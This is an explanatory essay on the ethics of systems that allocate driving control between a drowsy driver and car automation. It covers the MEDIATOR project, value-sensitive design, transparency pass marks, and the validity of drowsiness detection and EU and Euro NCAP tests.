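# Ethical requirements for systems that assign control between people and automation

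## What a mediating system is and what it decides

A mediating system decides, or recommends, whether a person or an automated machine should carry out a task at a given moment. Researchers have worked on such systems for military cockpits since the 1970s, and more recently for cars. Software agents that stop to ask their users for permission make a similar decision. The mediating system is distinct from the automation, the machine that can do the task, even when both run on the same computer. In a car, the automation can steer and brake, and the mediating system decides whether the driver should do so instead.

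Suppose a driver is steering her car home on a motorway at two in the morning after a long shift. A dashboard camera records that her eyelids stay shut a little longer with each blink. The car's automation can handle this road for the next forty minutes, until roadworks begin, and the display shows an offer for it to take over. She can accept, refuse or fail to notice, and the designers must have decided beforehand what happens in each case. The offer rests on two measures of fitness, which are estimates of how safely she and the automation can each drive, now and in the near future.

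### Who changes the allocation

Designers traditionally divided work between people and machines once, before the system went into use. Inagaki (2003) describes three ways to do this in *Adaptive Automation*. A designer can give each function to whichever party does it better, automate everything that technology allows and leave people the rest, or choose the cheaper option. The best-known guide to which party does what better is a list that Paul Fitts edited in 1951. It gives judgement and improvisation as human strengths, and speed, force and routine repetition as machine strengths.

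All three methods produce a fixed allocation. Inagaki objects that neither the person nor the automation is better at a task at all times, because people tire or come under time pressure, so a designer has to ask when each should act as well as which one. For example, no fixed division would suit a whole airline flight, since pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation at take-off, often give both to the automation in cruise, and may take one of them back for the descent.

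In adaptable automation, the person transfers control, as a driver does when she switches on cruise control. In adaptive automation, the machine transfers it, using criteria such as the operator's workload, the operator's performance or outside conditions. A transfer without such a criterion is not adaptive. Inagaki gives the example of pilots who have prepared for an automatic landing, but strong winds force the air traffic controller to send them to a runway that lacks the necessary equipment. They have to fly the approach by hand, over mountains and under time pressure, although nobody has judged that they would fly it better than the automation.

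The car on the motorway falls between the two kinds because the machine makes the judgement but leaves the change to the driver. If it took over without the driver's consent, it would be fully adaptive. Inagaki considers who decides to be one of the most crucial questions in the field, since giving a computer the final decision may conflict with the principle that people should keep final authority over automation.

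Following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, he also distinguishes sharing control from trading it. A lane-keeping system that adds force to the driver's steering shares control with her. When control is traded, one party at a time has the whole function, as would happen if the offer on the motorway were accepted.

### What the scales of automation leave out

Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in 1978, and Inagaki reproduces a simplified version. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options (2), a shortlist (3) or a single suggestion (4). At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, either always (7), on request (8) or at its own discretion (9).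 At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

For a driver who is nodding off, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. If she doesn't respond, she keeps steering at level 5, but the automation takes over at level 6. The scale doesn't cover whether she is in a state to approve or veto anything, who picks the level, or how control returns to her. A single number can also mislead because a system may automate some functions more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this in 2000 by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The motorway car collects and analyses data about the driver without her help, but waits for her consent before it acts.

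Carmakers and regulators mostly use another scale, the J3016 standard from the engineering body SAE International. *Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) summarises its levels by who is responsible. Level 0 is unassisted driving. At levels 1 and 2, the car assists and the human driver remains responsible. At levels 3 and 4, the automated system is responsible inside its operational design domain, the roads and conditions its makers designed it for, and the driver is responsible outside it. Level 5 needs no driver.

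These levels classify the technology, so they are the same for a rested driver and an exhausted one. Fiorentino and colleagues also point out that level 4 lets the driver stop paying attention, but the label doesn't indicate for how long, which she needs to know if she wants to sleep.

### The MEDIATOR project

The European Union funded a project called MEDIATOR to build the kind of system the motorway case requires. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, led it from May 2019 to April 2023. *Mediating between human driver and automation* (Christoph, Cleij et al., 2019) sets out the project's premise that whoever is fittest to drive should be in control. The paper starts from a model in which drivers make errors when the demands of the road exceed their capabilities, and extends it to the automation.

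The party judged fittest to drive may still be unfit. Christoph and colleagues therefore say that when a tired driver is still the safer choice, the system should also act to make her more alert, or at least to stop her getting worse. This means the system needs a fitness threshold for each party as well as a ranking of the two.

The project defined three use cases by what the driver may do and how much warning she gets. They correspond roughly to SAE levels 2, 3 and 4.

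| Use case | What the driver may do | When she must be able to drive |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous mediation | Supervise the road and the automation | At any moment |
| Driver standby | Read or answer email, but not sleep | Within seconds of a request |
| Time to sleep | Sleep | Within minutes of a request |

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the project summary in the European Commission's research database, describes four modules. Driver monitoring looks for fatigue, distraction and discomfort. Automation monitoring estimates whether the automation can drive at a given level now and in the near future. This estimate also gives a time budget, which is the time left before control must change hands. The decision logic combines the results of both monitoring modules with the driving context. The interface communicates with the driver through screens, lights, sounds and vibration.

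The decision logic has four roles:

- It recommends switches between the person and the available levels of automation. The offer on the motorway is one of these.
- It triggers corrective actions to restore the driver's fitness. In a Swedish test vehicle, a voice announced that the system had detected fatigue, the seat belt vibrated and a cushion in the seat inflated to make the driver sit up.
- It enforces emergency actions. If the driver did not respond to a further warning that she needed rest, the test design called for an emergency takeover, with every light in the cabin turning red.
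- It supplies the interface with information, such as the time budget.

For the weighing itself the designers expected to use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice under uncertainty.

The project later divided the three use cases into ten more specific ones. In one, which is almost exactly the motorway case, the system detects drowsiness and initiates a takeover by the automation. In another, the driver asks for control back, and the system returns it only after confirming that she is fit enough to drive.

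### What the evaluation measured

CORDIS reports six prototypes (two driving simulators, a virtual-reality set-up, two vehicles and a computer simulation), over 200 participants and 360 datasets. It also states that the system could reduce driver distraction by up to 40%. The totals cover very different kinds of studies, and the 40% figure probably comes from a small part of one study.

That study took place on public roads in Sweden with 50 drivers. It used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person plays the part of the machine. A professional drove from the right-hand seat. The participant sat on the left, with a wheel and pedals that did nothing, and pretended that the car was driving itself. Each participant rode an 82-kilometre route twice, once with the MEDIATOR interface and once with a simpler one. Thirteen participants came straight from a night shift.

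Fiorentino and colleagues measured distraction on the first stretch, about seven minutes in town, with usable data from 27 participants. Using eye tracking, they counted a participant as distracted once glances away from the road had used up a two-second allowance. The median share of time spent distracted was 1.12% with the simpler interface and 0.67% with MEDIATOR, a 40% fall that is likely the source of the published figure. Over seven minutes, that is a drop from roughly 4.7 seconds to 2.8. The median length of the longest spell of distraction also fell, from 1.8 seconds to 1.0, which may matter more for safety. The number of spells did not change significantly. The simpler interface gave no distraction warnings, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the rest of the design.

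The fatigue results are more directly relevant to the motorway case, but they are weaker. Sleepiness rose equally with both interfaces, though both included some kind of fatigue warning. Participants' ratings of their own sleepiness did not change significantly from just before a warning to just after it. Ratings did fall around the time of a wake-up message at the end of the time-to-sleep stretch, by an average of 0.57 points on a nine-point scale, but by only 0.26 among the shift workers. They had also begun to fall before the message, as the car neared the city. These results provide no evidence that an alert can make a sleep-deprived person fit to drive. A mediating system that detects real sleepiness therefore has to rely on the automation or get the car safely off the road.

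When a system offers to take over, the driver may not accept without prompting. When the MEDIATOR interface proposed a higher level of automation that had become available in ordinary driving, the experimenter had to prompt the switch 7 times among 44 participants. When the proposal came while participants were busy with a distracting task, the experimenter had to prompt it 24 times among 42. Participants were thus less likely to switch unaided when they needed the offer more. The distraction was artificial, a loud alarm that they could silence only by pressing buttons, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a drowsy driver.

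An experimenter in the back seat triggered the fatigue warnings by hand, using participants' ratings and a heart-rate algorithm, and most high-level decisions were scripted. A second vehicle ran the real decision logic in real time, but it had only level 2 automation, so the driver had to keep supervising. Seven professionals each drove it ten times, and its distraction warnings proved too sensitive. No prototype tested on the road combined a working decision logic with automation that could take over from a sleeping driver.

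*Results of the MEDIATOR driving simulator evaluation studies*, by Borowsky, Schwarz-Chassidim and colleagues, reports that 88% of participants aged 19 to 75 intended to use the system in future cars, and 86% expected it to make roads safer. Neither their expectation nor the project's own crash estimate measures crashes prevented. CORDIS states that MEDIATOR could have prevented 17,738 rear-end collisions outside towns in Germany in 2019, and 13,012 in 2020, assuming the system is 50% effective. If true effectiveness were 25%, the same reasoning would presumably give half as many.

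### Control, authority, ability and responsibility

An alert person driving an ordinary car has control, authority, ability and responsibility. Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study cooperation between people and automated vehicles, distinguish these four things. Control is carrying out the task. Authority is permission to exercise control or to change who exercises it. Ability is being capable of doing the task safely, and fitness is the system's estimate of that ability. Responsibility is having to answer for what happens.

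On the motorway, ability becomes separated from control, authority and responsibility before anyone presses a button. The driver still has control, authority and responsibility but is losing the ability that would justify them. The automation is able to drive for the next forty minutes but has none of the other three. The mediating system never steers, but it may have the authority to decide whether the driver or the automation does.

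If she accepts the offer and the car enters driver standby, control passes to the automation, but she still has a duty to respond within seconds when the car prompts her to drive. If she falls asleep as the car approaches the roadworks, she still has that duty but cannot meet it. If she refuses the offer, control and authority stay with the less able party, which raises the question of whether the car may overrule her. If the car takes over in an emergency without her consent, its authority comes from the maker who designed it to do so and the regulator who allowed it on the road. Better sensors would improve the estimate of her ability in all of these cases, but they could not settle who should have authority or who should answer for a crash.

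The MEDIATOR designers counted validity, human autonomy, transparency and accountability among the ethical considerations for their system. Validity requires that measurements and decisions reflect what they are meant to reflect, such as a driver's actual fitness to drive. Human autonomy requires that people can direct their actions according to their own reasons. Transparency requires that the system's state, reasons and limits are available in a usable form to those who need them. Accountability requires that identifiable people or organisations explain a decision and bear its consequences.

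The driver has a stake in all four, since a wrong estimate can lead the system to take control from her when she is fit to drive or leave her in control when she is not. Other road users bear much of the same risk, but they can't see the system's display or decline its offers, and nobody asked them whether a tired driver or her car should be in control. The maker sets the thresholds long before that night and may have to defend them after a crash. The regulator has to decide whether to permit the design, and it relies on the company that wants to sell it for much of the evidence.

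## How an ethical principle becomes a design requirement

The principles of validity, human autonomy, transparency and accountability are too general for an engineer to build from. If a carmaker tells its designers to make the motorway car transparent, they still don't know what the display should show, when it should show it or how many drivers can misread it before the design is unacceptable. They have to turn the principle into requirements, making value judgements at every step.

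### Value sensitive design and the values hierarchy

Batya Friedman, a researcher in human–computer interaction, and her colleagues have worked since the 1980s on value sensitive design, a method in which designers attend to moral values throughout a project. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) describes the usual stages. Designers find out whom the product affects and what those people value, define the values and make them specific, deal with conflicts between them, test prototypes, and keep monitoring the product in use.

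The people affected include indirect stakeholders, who never use the product. For the motorway car, these are the other road users. Designers can't simply adopt what stakeholders want, because people may consider something important even though it has no moral value. Van de Poel notes, for example, that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or age.

He proposed a values hierarchy with three levels to make values specific. Values are at the top, followed by norms, which specify what a value requires in a given setting, and then design requirements. A designer can work down from values, specifying each level, or start with a requirement and ask what it is for. For example, if a steering wheel vibrates whenever control changes hands, its designers may have added the vibration for safety, for transparency or because a competitor's car has it.

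One of his examples is housing for hens, from the Delft Design for Values Institute's lecture report *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018). The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements are at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

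Before writing norms, designers need a conception of the value, which is an account of what the value consists in. If a hen's welfare consists in meeting her natural needs, space and nests are obvious norms. If it consists in how she feels, designers might measure her stress instead. The lecture report therefore argues that the hierarchy should have a fourth level, for conceptions, between values and norms.

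### What makes a specification good

A norm should be a fitting and sufficient response to the value it is based on. A requirement should specify where it applies, what it is meant to achieve and what the designers must do. It should also come with a test that the product could fail and that someone other than the designers could run.

A requirement can be precise and still be insufficient. Anyone with a ruler can check the 450 square centimetres, but that is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and a critic could reasonably argue that it is too little living space.

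A requirement can suit one setting and fail in another. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farm technology, includes a worked example for human autonomy. One of its norms is to refrain from manipulating users' decisions, which leads to requirements to show users all their options, give them information about the alternatives and set out the pros and cons. A farmer at a desk would probably benefit from all of this, but a drowsy driver at motorway speed would have to take her eyes off the road to read it, and might decide less well as a result.

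The hierarchy also applies only after a team has decided what to build. Someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should refuse to design a battery cage, and Van de Poel acknowledged that his approach doesn't cover this. Similarly, the hierarchy can help a team design a better warning for a sleeping driver, but the team has to decide separately whether the car should let her sleep.

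### From transparency to a pass mark

Suppose a team is working on transparency for the motorway car. The figures in this example are illustrations and come from no experiment.

The team begins with a conception of transparency as covering the system's state, reasons and limits. It decides that the driver needs to know the current state most urgently, so it sets the norm that drivers must always know whether they or the car is steering. This norm is a fitting response because it guards against mode confusion, a person's mistaken belief about which tasks the automation is performing. It isn't sufficient, because a driver could know that the car is steering without knowing that it will stop steering in two minutes. The team will also need norms for reasons and limits.

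A first attempt at a requirement might be that the display must clearly show who is steering. Nobody could fail a car on that, because "clearly" has no test. A better version would be:

> Sixty licensed drivers, twenty of them after a night without sleep, use the car in a simulator. Ten seconds after a transfer of control, the experimenter blanks the display and asks each driver once who is steering. At least 57 of the 60 (95%) must answer correctly within three seconds. No driver who is steering may answer that the car is steering.

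The experimenter blanks the display because a driver who can still see it could look up the answer when asked. The test includes sleep-deprived drivers because the system is meant for people like them, and results from rested volunteers may not apply. The last sentence separates two errors that would count equally in a single percentage. A driver who wrongly thinks she is steering may grip the wheel unnecessarily, but one who wrongly thinks the car is steering may leave it unsteered.

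The norm requires "always", but a 95% pass mark allows one driver in twenty to be wrong. The team has to justify that gap, perhaps by showing that a sensor in the wheel would catch the remaining cases. Even if 57 of 60 drivers (95%) answer correctly, the true share among all drivers could plausibly be as low as 86%. To show with 95% confidence that the true share exceeds 95%, the team would need at least 59 drivers, all answering correctly.

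The requirement leaves the choice of lights, sounds or text open, so the team can pick whichever gets drivers over the pass mark.

### How far existing guidance reaches

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), written by an expert group for the European Commission, makes 20 recommendations. Most state norms. For example, interfaces should allow for drivers' known tendencies towards inattention and fatigue, and explanations of the technology should be easy to understand. The group was slightly more specific about explanations, favouring counterfactual ones, which identify what would have had to be different for the car to act otherwise. None of the recommendations sets a numerical threshold for a car to meet. The group expected manufacturers, policymakers and researchers to make them that specific in their own fields.

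The engineering body IEEE published a standard for this process, IEEE 7000, in 2021. Under it, a team collects values from stakeholders, ranks them, derives requirements and keeps a register that links each requirement to the value behind it. The team examines the product using several ethical theories, including utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and duty ethics. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), an empirical study, supports using more than one theory, since it found that different theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology. IEEE 7000 explains how to derive requirements but leaves their content to the team, so a company could follow every step and still choose a pass mark that is easy to meet.

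Engineers and philosophers in Milan started from the bottom instead. Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, take one function of a car at a time and ask four questions about human autonomy:

- Should this function stay under the user's control?
- What would it mean to be in control of it?
- How would that affect other aims, such as safety, traffic management and access for people who can't drive?
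- Is it feasible in a highly automated car?

If cars choose their own routes, traffic becomes more predictable and uses less energy, but a passenger may want to avoid the street where her former partner lives. Letting her choose the route would respect her wishes but complicate the interface and make traffic less predictable. It is harder to decide what counts as control when a car takes over from a drowsy driver. The driver might be in control if she can veto the takeover at the time, or if she chose the setting that morning while she was alert.

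Fossa and colleagues ask which algorithms may stay opaque to users and why, which need explaining, how best to explain them, and what users must already know to follow the explanation. They point out that people get a driving licence without studying mechanical engineering, so a car needn't explain everything it does. They also concede that a team looking at one function at a time may miss problems that arise between functions. This limitation is serious for a mediating system because an error in the fitness estimate affects the offer, the display and the handover.

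The MEDIATOR designers wrote a list for their own system early in the project. They separated functional requirements, which cover what the system does, from non-functional ones, which cover its overall qualities. The non-functional list requires the system to:

- work continuously and in real time
- suit more than one model of car
- be trustworthy and transparent, so that users accept it and feel comfortable
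- be secure, both physically and against cyberattack
- take little time to learn, for a broad range of drivers
- cope with errors, and keep drivers from losing their skills
- be cost-effective

The designers left the exact limits for later. This list presents transparency as a way to improve acceptance and comfort, and the only detail under that heading is that sensors should measure the driver's fitness unobtrusively. That rule is reasonable, but it has little to do with what the driver knows. A reassuring display could make drivers comfortable and still leave them unsure who is steering. The designers named awareness of the current mode as a challenge in all three of their use cases, but the list includes no minimum standard for it.

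Human autonomy and accountability aren't on the list, but the functional requirements include a forced takeover from an unfit driver as a possible action. This function builds a decision about human autonomy into the design without a stated norm to justify it.

### Two teams, one principle

Competent teams can start from the same principle and derive different requirements. Van de Poel shows this with privacy, which people understand as secrecy, as control over their information, or as respect for the norms of the setting where they shared it. He applies the three conceptions to a health app, but they would also lead to three designs for the camera that watches the driver's eyelids. If privacy means secrecy, the car would analyse the images on board and delete them. If it means control, the driver would decide who receives them. If it means respect for the norms of the setting, the car might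 send data to a repair shop to fix a faulty sensor, but never to the driver's employer.

Transparency divides teams in the same way. In the table, the figures are again illustrations.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | The driver knows the system's current state | The driver can judge the system's decisions |
| Norm | She must always know who is steering | She must know why the car offers to take over |
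| Requirement | A light visible from any seating position shows who is steering | Each offer gives its main reason and how long the automation can drive |
| Pass mark | 95% of test drivers name who is steering | 80% of test drivers state the reason for the offer |

Each team's car could fail the other team's test. Team A's coloured light doesn't give reasons, and drivers of Team B's car might read the message but overlook the mode. Neither team has made a mistake, and better engineering wouldn't settle which test a regulator should adopt. The regulator could require both tests, but drivers can give the display only limited attention.

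People also differ on how much each requirement matters. In *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design*, Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021) separately ranked the same ethical requirements for six classes of robot, including transport robots, and their rankings differed. Three people are a very small sample, but they had written the list together, so one might have expected them to agree more than strangers would.

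### The objection that principles are too vague

For some critics, this variety shows that principles can't guide design. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counts at least 84 initiatives that had issued ethical principles for AI. He argues that their agreement hides conflicts that appear only when someone applies a word like "fairness", because people can sincerely and rationally disagree about what it means. Broad support for a principle therefore doesn't justify the norms and requirements that designers derive from it, and each step needs its own justification.

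*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) argues that when engineers build machines that reason from ethical rules, they can implement a general guideline only in a reduced form, with one interpretation fixed in advance.

Mittelstadt also doubts that written codes change behaviour. He notes that professionals often follow them as a checklist, without reflection. He cites a study in which the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional body for computing, had little effect on software engineers' decisions. A meta-analysis he cites found that a code reduces unethical behaviour only if an organisation makes it part of its culture and enforces it. He has similar doubts about value sensitive design, which researchers have tried mostly in universities. He argues that it brings values into the discussion but can't build them into a product, and that designers who use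 it struggle to show how far the finished product reflects them.

Proponents of the method accept much of this. Van de Poel writes that values are too general to guide design directly, so he wants designers to specify them. He adds that people who disagree about values may still agree on a set of requirements. Teams A and B, for example, could both accept a light and a short message for different reasons. He also recommends testing prototypes to check whether a design realises the intended value. This partly answers the complaint about measurement, although a test like the one with sixty drivers measures only the conception of the value that its designers chose.

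Another reply is that tools for the work already exist. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) reviews publicly available methods for putting AI ethics principles into practice. Mittelstadt cites that review and grants that many methods exist. He objects that they are unproven in commercial development, where consultation costs money and delays a launch, so a longer list of tools doesn't answer his objection.

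Fossa and colleagues agree that no checklist can replace moral judgement, and they offer their questions as a structure for discussion. But a team could also treat a question such as "Should this function stay under the user's control?" as a box to tick, without discussing it. A pass mark carries a similar risk, because once a car has passed, its designers have little reason to ask whether the test was the right one.

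The objection is strongest against a company that only announces a commitment to transparency. A team that publishes its conception, norm and pass mark is less open to it, because critics have something definite to dispute. Mittelstadt calls for case studies of real products, documentation, independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems, and doesn't propose abandoning principles.

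### Making the choice open to challenge

Van de Poel identifies four things that stakeholders may disagree about: whether a value is relevant to the design, how much it matters compared with others, which conception of it is best, and how to specify it. The Delft Design for Values Institute reports his suggestion that designers draw up a hierarchy for each stakeholder and compare them to find where the real friction lies. A team's records should let an outsider do the same with the finished design. For the motorway car, they would need to include:

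- the conception of transparency that the team chose, the ones it rejected and why
- the reason for each norm and each figure, including the 95%
- the people the team consulted, and any objections it overruled
- the test procedure and every result, including those of versions that failed
- the person who approved the requirement, and the events that would reopen it

The last item matters because conceptions change after a product goes on sale. Van de Poel's example is Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera. People felt it invaded their privacy even when it wasn't recording, so a design that protected only their data would not have solved the problem. Drivers may come to feel the same about a camera pointed at their faces.

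A union of night-shift nurses could use these records to challenge the test while accepting the norm that a driver must always know who is steering. The test permitted three mistakes among sixty drivers, only twenty of whom had gone without sleep. All three mistakes could come from those twenty, so the car could pass even if 15% of the sleep-deprived drivers were wrong about who was steering. The union could make this case only if the carmaker had to release the results for each group, and it would get an answer only if someone had the power to demand one.

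## Validity: measuring whether the person and the automation are fit to take control

A car can correctly show who is steering even when the system has given control to the wrong one. If the system measures the driver's fitness incorrectly, it may take control from her when she is rested or leave her steering when she is about to fall asleep. Measuring the automation's fitness incorrectly is just as dangerous, because she may hand control to automation that can't handle the road. These harms make validity an ethical requirement as well as a technical one. Her consent is also worth less if the offer she accepts is based on a false measurement, however clearly the car displays the offer.

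### From eyelids to a forecast

The system has to infer fitness to drive because no sensor measures it directly. It records signals, turns them into indicators such as eyelid closure, combines the indicators into a score, and uses the score to predict when the driver will become fit or unfit. Each step adds an inference that needs to be checked separately.

Many fatigue monitors use the steering-angle sensor that a car already has for stability control. Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* that carmakers often combine its signal with the time of day and the length of the drive. Newer systems point a camera at the driver's face, and software locates her eyes, eyelids and head in each image. Engineers can check the software's output against images that people have labelled by hand. A mediating system needs the camera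 because, once the automation steers, the steering signal can no longer show whether the driver has fallen asleep on standby.

Common indicators are the percentage of time that the eyelids are closed, known as PERCLOS, and the direction of gaze. A tester can check a gaze measurement by telling a driver where to look. Borowsky, Oron-Gilad and colleagues report in *Behavioural markers for degraded human performance* that an early MEDIATOR prototype had an F-score of 92.75% for classifying eyes as off the road. An F-score combines the share of real cases that a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct. But a driver can look at the road and still miss hazards. In one of the project's simulator studies, people supervising level 2 automation glanced at fewer hazards than people driving manually, whether or not they had a second task.

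Researchers often score fatigue with the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The prototype differed from the reference ratings by about half a point on average, and was about 90% accurate when it only had to sort drivers into two classes. A half-point error hardly matters for a driver at level 4, but it can put a driver at level 7.5 on the wrong side of a threshold at 8.

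The scale also measures how sleepy people feel, which isn't the same as how well they can drive. Borowsky and colleagues found that drivers who played a memory game while supervising the automation felt less sleepy than those who didn't. In another of their experiments, drivers with a second task had about a 0.54 probability of identifying a hazard, compared with 0.91 for drivers without a second task. An activity can therefore improve the fatigue score while making the driver less fit to take over.

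MEDIATOR's designers expressed the final prediction as "time to driver unfitness" and "time to driver fitness". A drowsy driver might have fifteen minutes before she becomes unfit, and a sleeping one might need five minutes to become fit. Checking the first prediction requires letting the drowsy driver continue driving. A working system prevents this check, because once the automation takes over, nobody finds out whether she would have become unfit when predicted.

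The EU's rule on drowsiness warnings, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), deals with a similar problem by recommending that testers mute the warnings. For tests on real roads, it also requires a safety backup, such as a second driver with pedals, to step in when the participant can no longer control the car safely. Researchers can therefore follow the last and most dangerous stage of growing drowsiness only in a simulator, where participants know they can't really crash.

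### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose drivers are drowsy 2% of the time, and a detector catches 90% of drowsy moments but raises a false alarm in 5% of alert ones. In 1,000 moments of driving, 20 are drowsy and the detector catches 18 of them. The other 980 are alert, and it raises a false alarm in 49. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, concern a drowsy driver.

If the detector found all 20 drowsy drivers, the share of correct alarms would rise only to 29%. If it still caught 18 but gave false alarms in 1% of alert moments, the share would be about 65%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 98% of the time.

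The share of alarms that are correct also depends on who is driving. Among drivers who are drowsy 20% of the time, perhaps night-shift workers on their way home, 82% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. This is a good reason to use the time of day as an input. But a nurse who has slept well before her shift may then get more alarms than a daytime commuter who drives the same way.

Real systems may catch far fewer cases than the detector in this example. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, asks carmakers to report how well their systems perform. Its *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests the values below but stresses that they are indicative and not a condition for passing.

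| Driver's state | Share detected | False alerts per hour | Driving time per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long glance away from the road | 60–80% | 0.05 | 20 hours |
| Drowsiness | 40% | 0.5 | 2 hours |
| Microsleep | 40% | 0.01 | 100 hours |
| Sleep | 40% | 0.005 | 200 hours |
| Unresponsive | 60% | 0.001 | 1,000 hours |

A driver who is drowsy 2% of the time might have four half-hour drowsy spells in 100 hours of driving. A system with the suggested values would detect between one and two of them and give about 50 false alerts, so only about 3% of its alerts would be correct. A driver can ignore a mistaken chime every two hours but could hardly accept the system mistakenly taking control that often. The suggested limits are much stricter for detecting an unresponsive driver, whose condition may trigger an automatic stop.

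### Drivers the average leaves out

Suppliers and fleet operators told Deans and colleagues that camera systems had improved greatly in the previous two or three years, partly because developers had far more images to train them on. They said the systems worked better with sunglasses, facial hair and masks, though it was still hard to make them work for every driver. Suppliers have an interest in saying their products have improved. The review found no industry standard for testing the systems or validating them on real roads, so buyers can't safely compare different makers' accuracy figures.

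Differences between people can cause measurement errors. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) requires systems to work for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and for people whose eyes open between 6 and 12 millimetres when alert. Software that used one fixed eyelid gap as its sign of sleepiness could classify an alert driver with narrow eyes as drowsy.

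Comparing each driver with her own normal state would avoid this mistake but can introduce another. The protocol allows a system up to ten minutes at the start of each journey to learn before it detects drowsiness. If a nurse sets off exhausted, the system may learn to treat her slow blinks as normal.

The protocol also requires systems to work through clear glasses, but if dark sunglasses prevent the camera from monitoring the driver, the system only has to inform the driver within ten seconds. A mediating system would then have no reading of the driver's fitness, which could exclude someone who wears dark lenses because of a medical condition. The protocol's list of driver characteristics doesn't include disability, although a drooping eyelid or an artificial eye could plausibly confuse software that tracks eyelids and gaze.

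A test can also include people from a group without showing that the system works for the group as a whole. For distraction tests, Euro NCAP's guidance suggests including two people with the darkest skin types, two over the age of 55 and one whose eyes open 6 to 8 millimetres. If a system works for both people tested from a group, it could still work for as few as 22% of the whole group, at the usual 95% confidence level. For drowsiness tests, the guidance doesn't suggest a number of people.

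### What the official tests require

The EU drowsiness rule requires a warning by level 8 on the Karolinska scale, where people are sleepy and making some effort to stay awake. The carmaker runs the validation test itself, with at least ten participants who rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. The system passes if it detects more than 40% of drowsy events on average, or 35% on an open road. If ten drivers each become drowsy once on an open road, the system can miss six of them and still pass. The Commission chose a threshold it considered "realistic and attainable", given how immature the technology was.

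An average can also hide a complete failure for one person. A system that detected 45% of events for nine participants and none for the tenth would average 40.5% and pass. The Commission prefers an alternative criterion that accounts for the spread between participants, but a carmaker has to meet only one of the two criteria.

The acceptance criteria set no limit on false alarms. A carmaker may exclude participants who never became drowsy, along with any false alarms they received. A buzzer that sounded every five minutes would detect every drowsy driver and meet the numerical criterion, though it would violate the rule's general requirement to minimise errors. An independent technical service reviews the carmaker's evidence and runs at least one test, but the carmaker proposes the procedure.

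A separate EU rule covers distraction warnings and, according to Deans and colleagues, applies to all new vehicles from July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) require a warning when the driver looks down, for example at a phone in her lap, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. They don't require one for a long look through a side window, and a carmaker can choose whether to detect a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else.

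Inspectors need only one test driver for their spot check, and that person has no facial hair and wears no glasses, hat or mask unless the carmaker agrees to a harder test. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the system works for a bearded driver with glasses. The European Commission also lets inspectors repeat a test and vary the distracted behaviour, because it considers uncertainties inherent in all such systems. Outside the EU, a United Nations session in March 2026 adopted a text modelled on the EU rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

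Euro NCAP's tests are voluntary and more varied. Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a test driver looks away from the road or shuts her eyes while wearing a randomly chosen cap, hat, mask or pair of dark sunglasses. Euro NCAP also randomly selects the places she must look at and tells the laboratory which ones before testing begins. An official quoted by Auto Express explains the general move towards variation by saying that everyone knows the formula for five stars.

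To test whether a system detects sleep, Euro NCAP has an alert person close her eyes with her head upright, and the warning should come after three seconds. This checks the timing precisely, but a person who is really falling asleep may let her head drop or half-close her eyes. For drowsiness, which is hard to act, Euro NCAP relies on the carmaker's documents and reserves the right to check them. During a drive on public roads, its tester also notes irrelevant warnings, such as drowsiness alerts when she feels alert. Euro NCAP sets no numerical limit on false alarms, but it can withhold points if there are serious problems.

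All these tests concern detecting unfit drivers. But before returning control, a mediating system has to establish that the driver is fit, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of that. Suppose 200 people are driving home from night shifts and half of them are drowsy. A detector that raises an alarm for 40% of drowsy drivers and 5% of alert ones would raise none for 60 drowsy drivers and 95 alert ones, so nearly four in ten of the drivers without an alarm would be drowsy.

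Deans and colleagues note that the EU rules and Euro NCAP's tests are meant for conventional cars and not specifically for level 3 automation, which returns control to a driver who has stopped watching the road. *Overview of MEDIATOR recommendations legal and regulatory aspects* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) recommends trials across several laboratories and common validation criteria for driver monitoring.

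### The automation's estimate of its own fitness

The mediating system also needs to assess how well the automation can drive. Christoph and colleagues wanted the automation to report its reliability now and over the next few seconds to minutes, with reasons for any decline. The simplest check is whether the car is inside its operational design domain. A map gives the type of road, and sensors report the car's speed and the weather.

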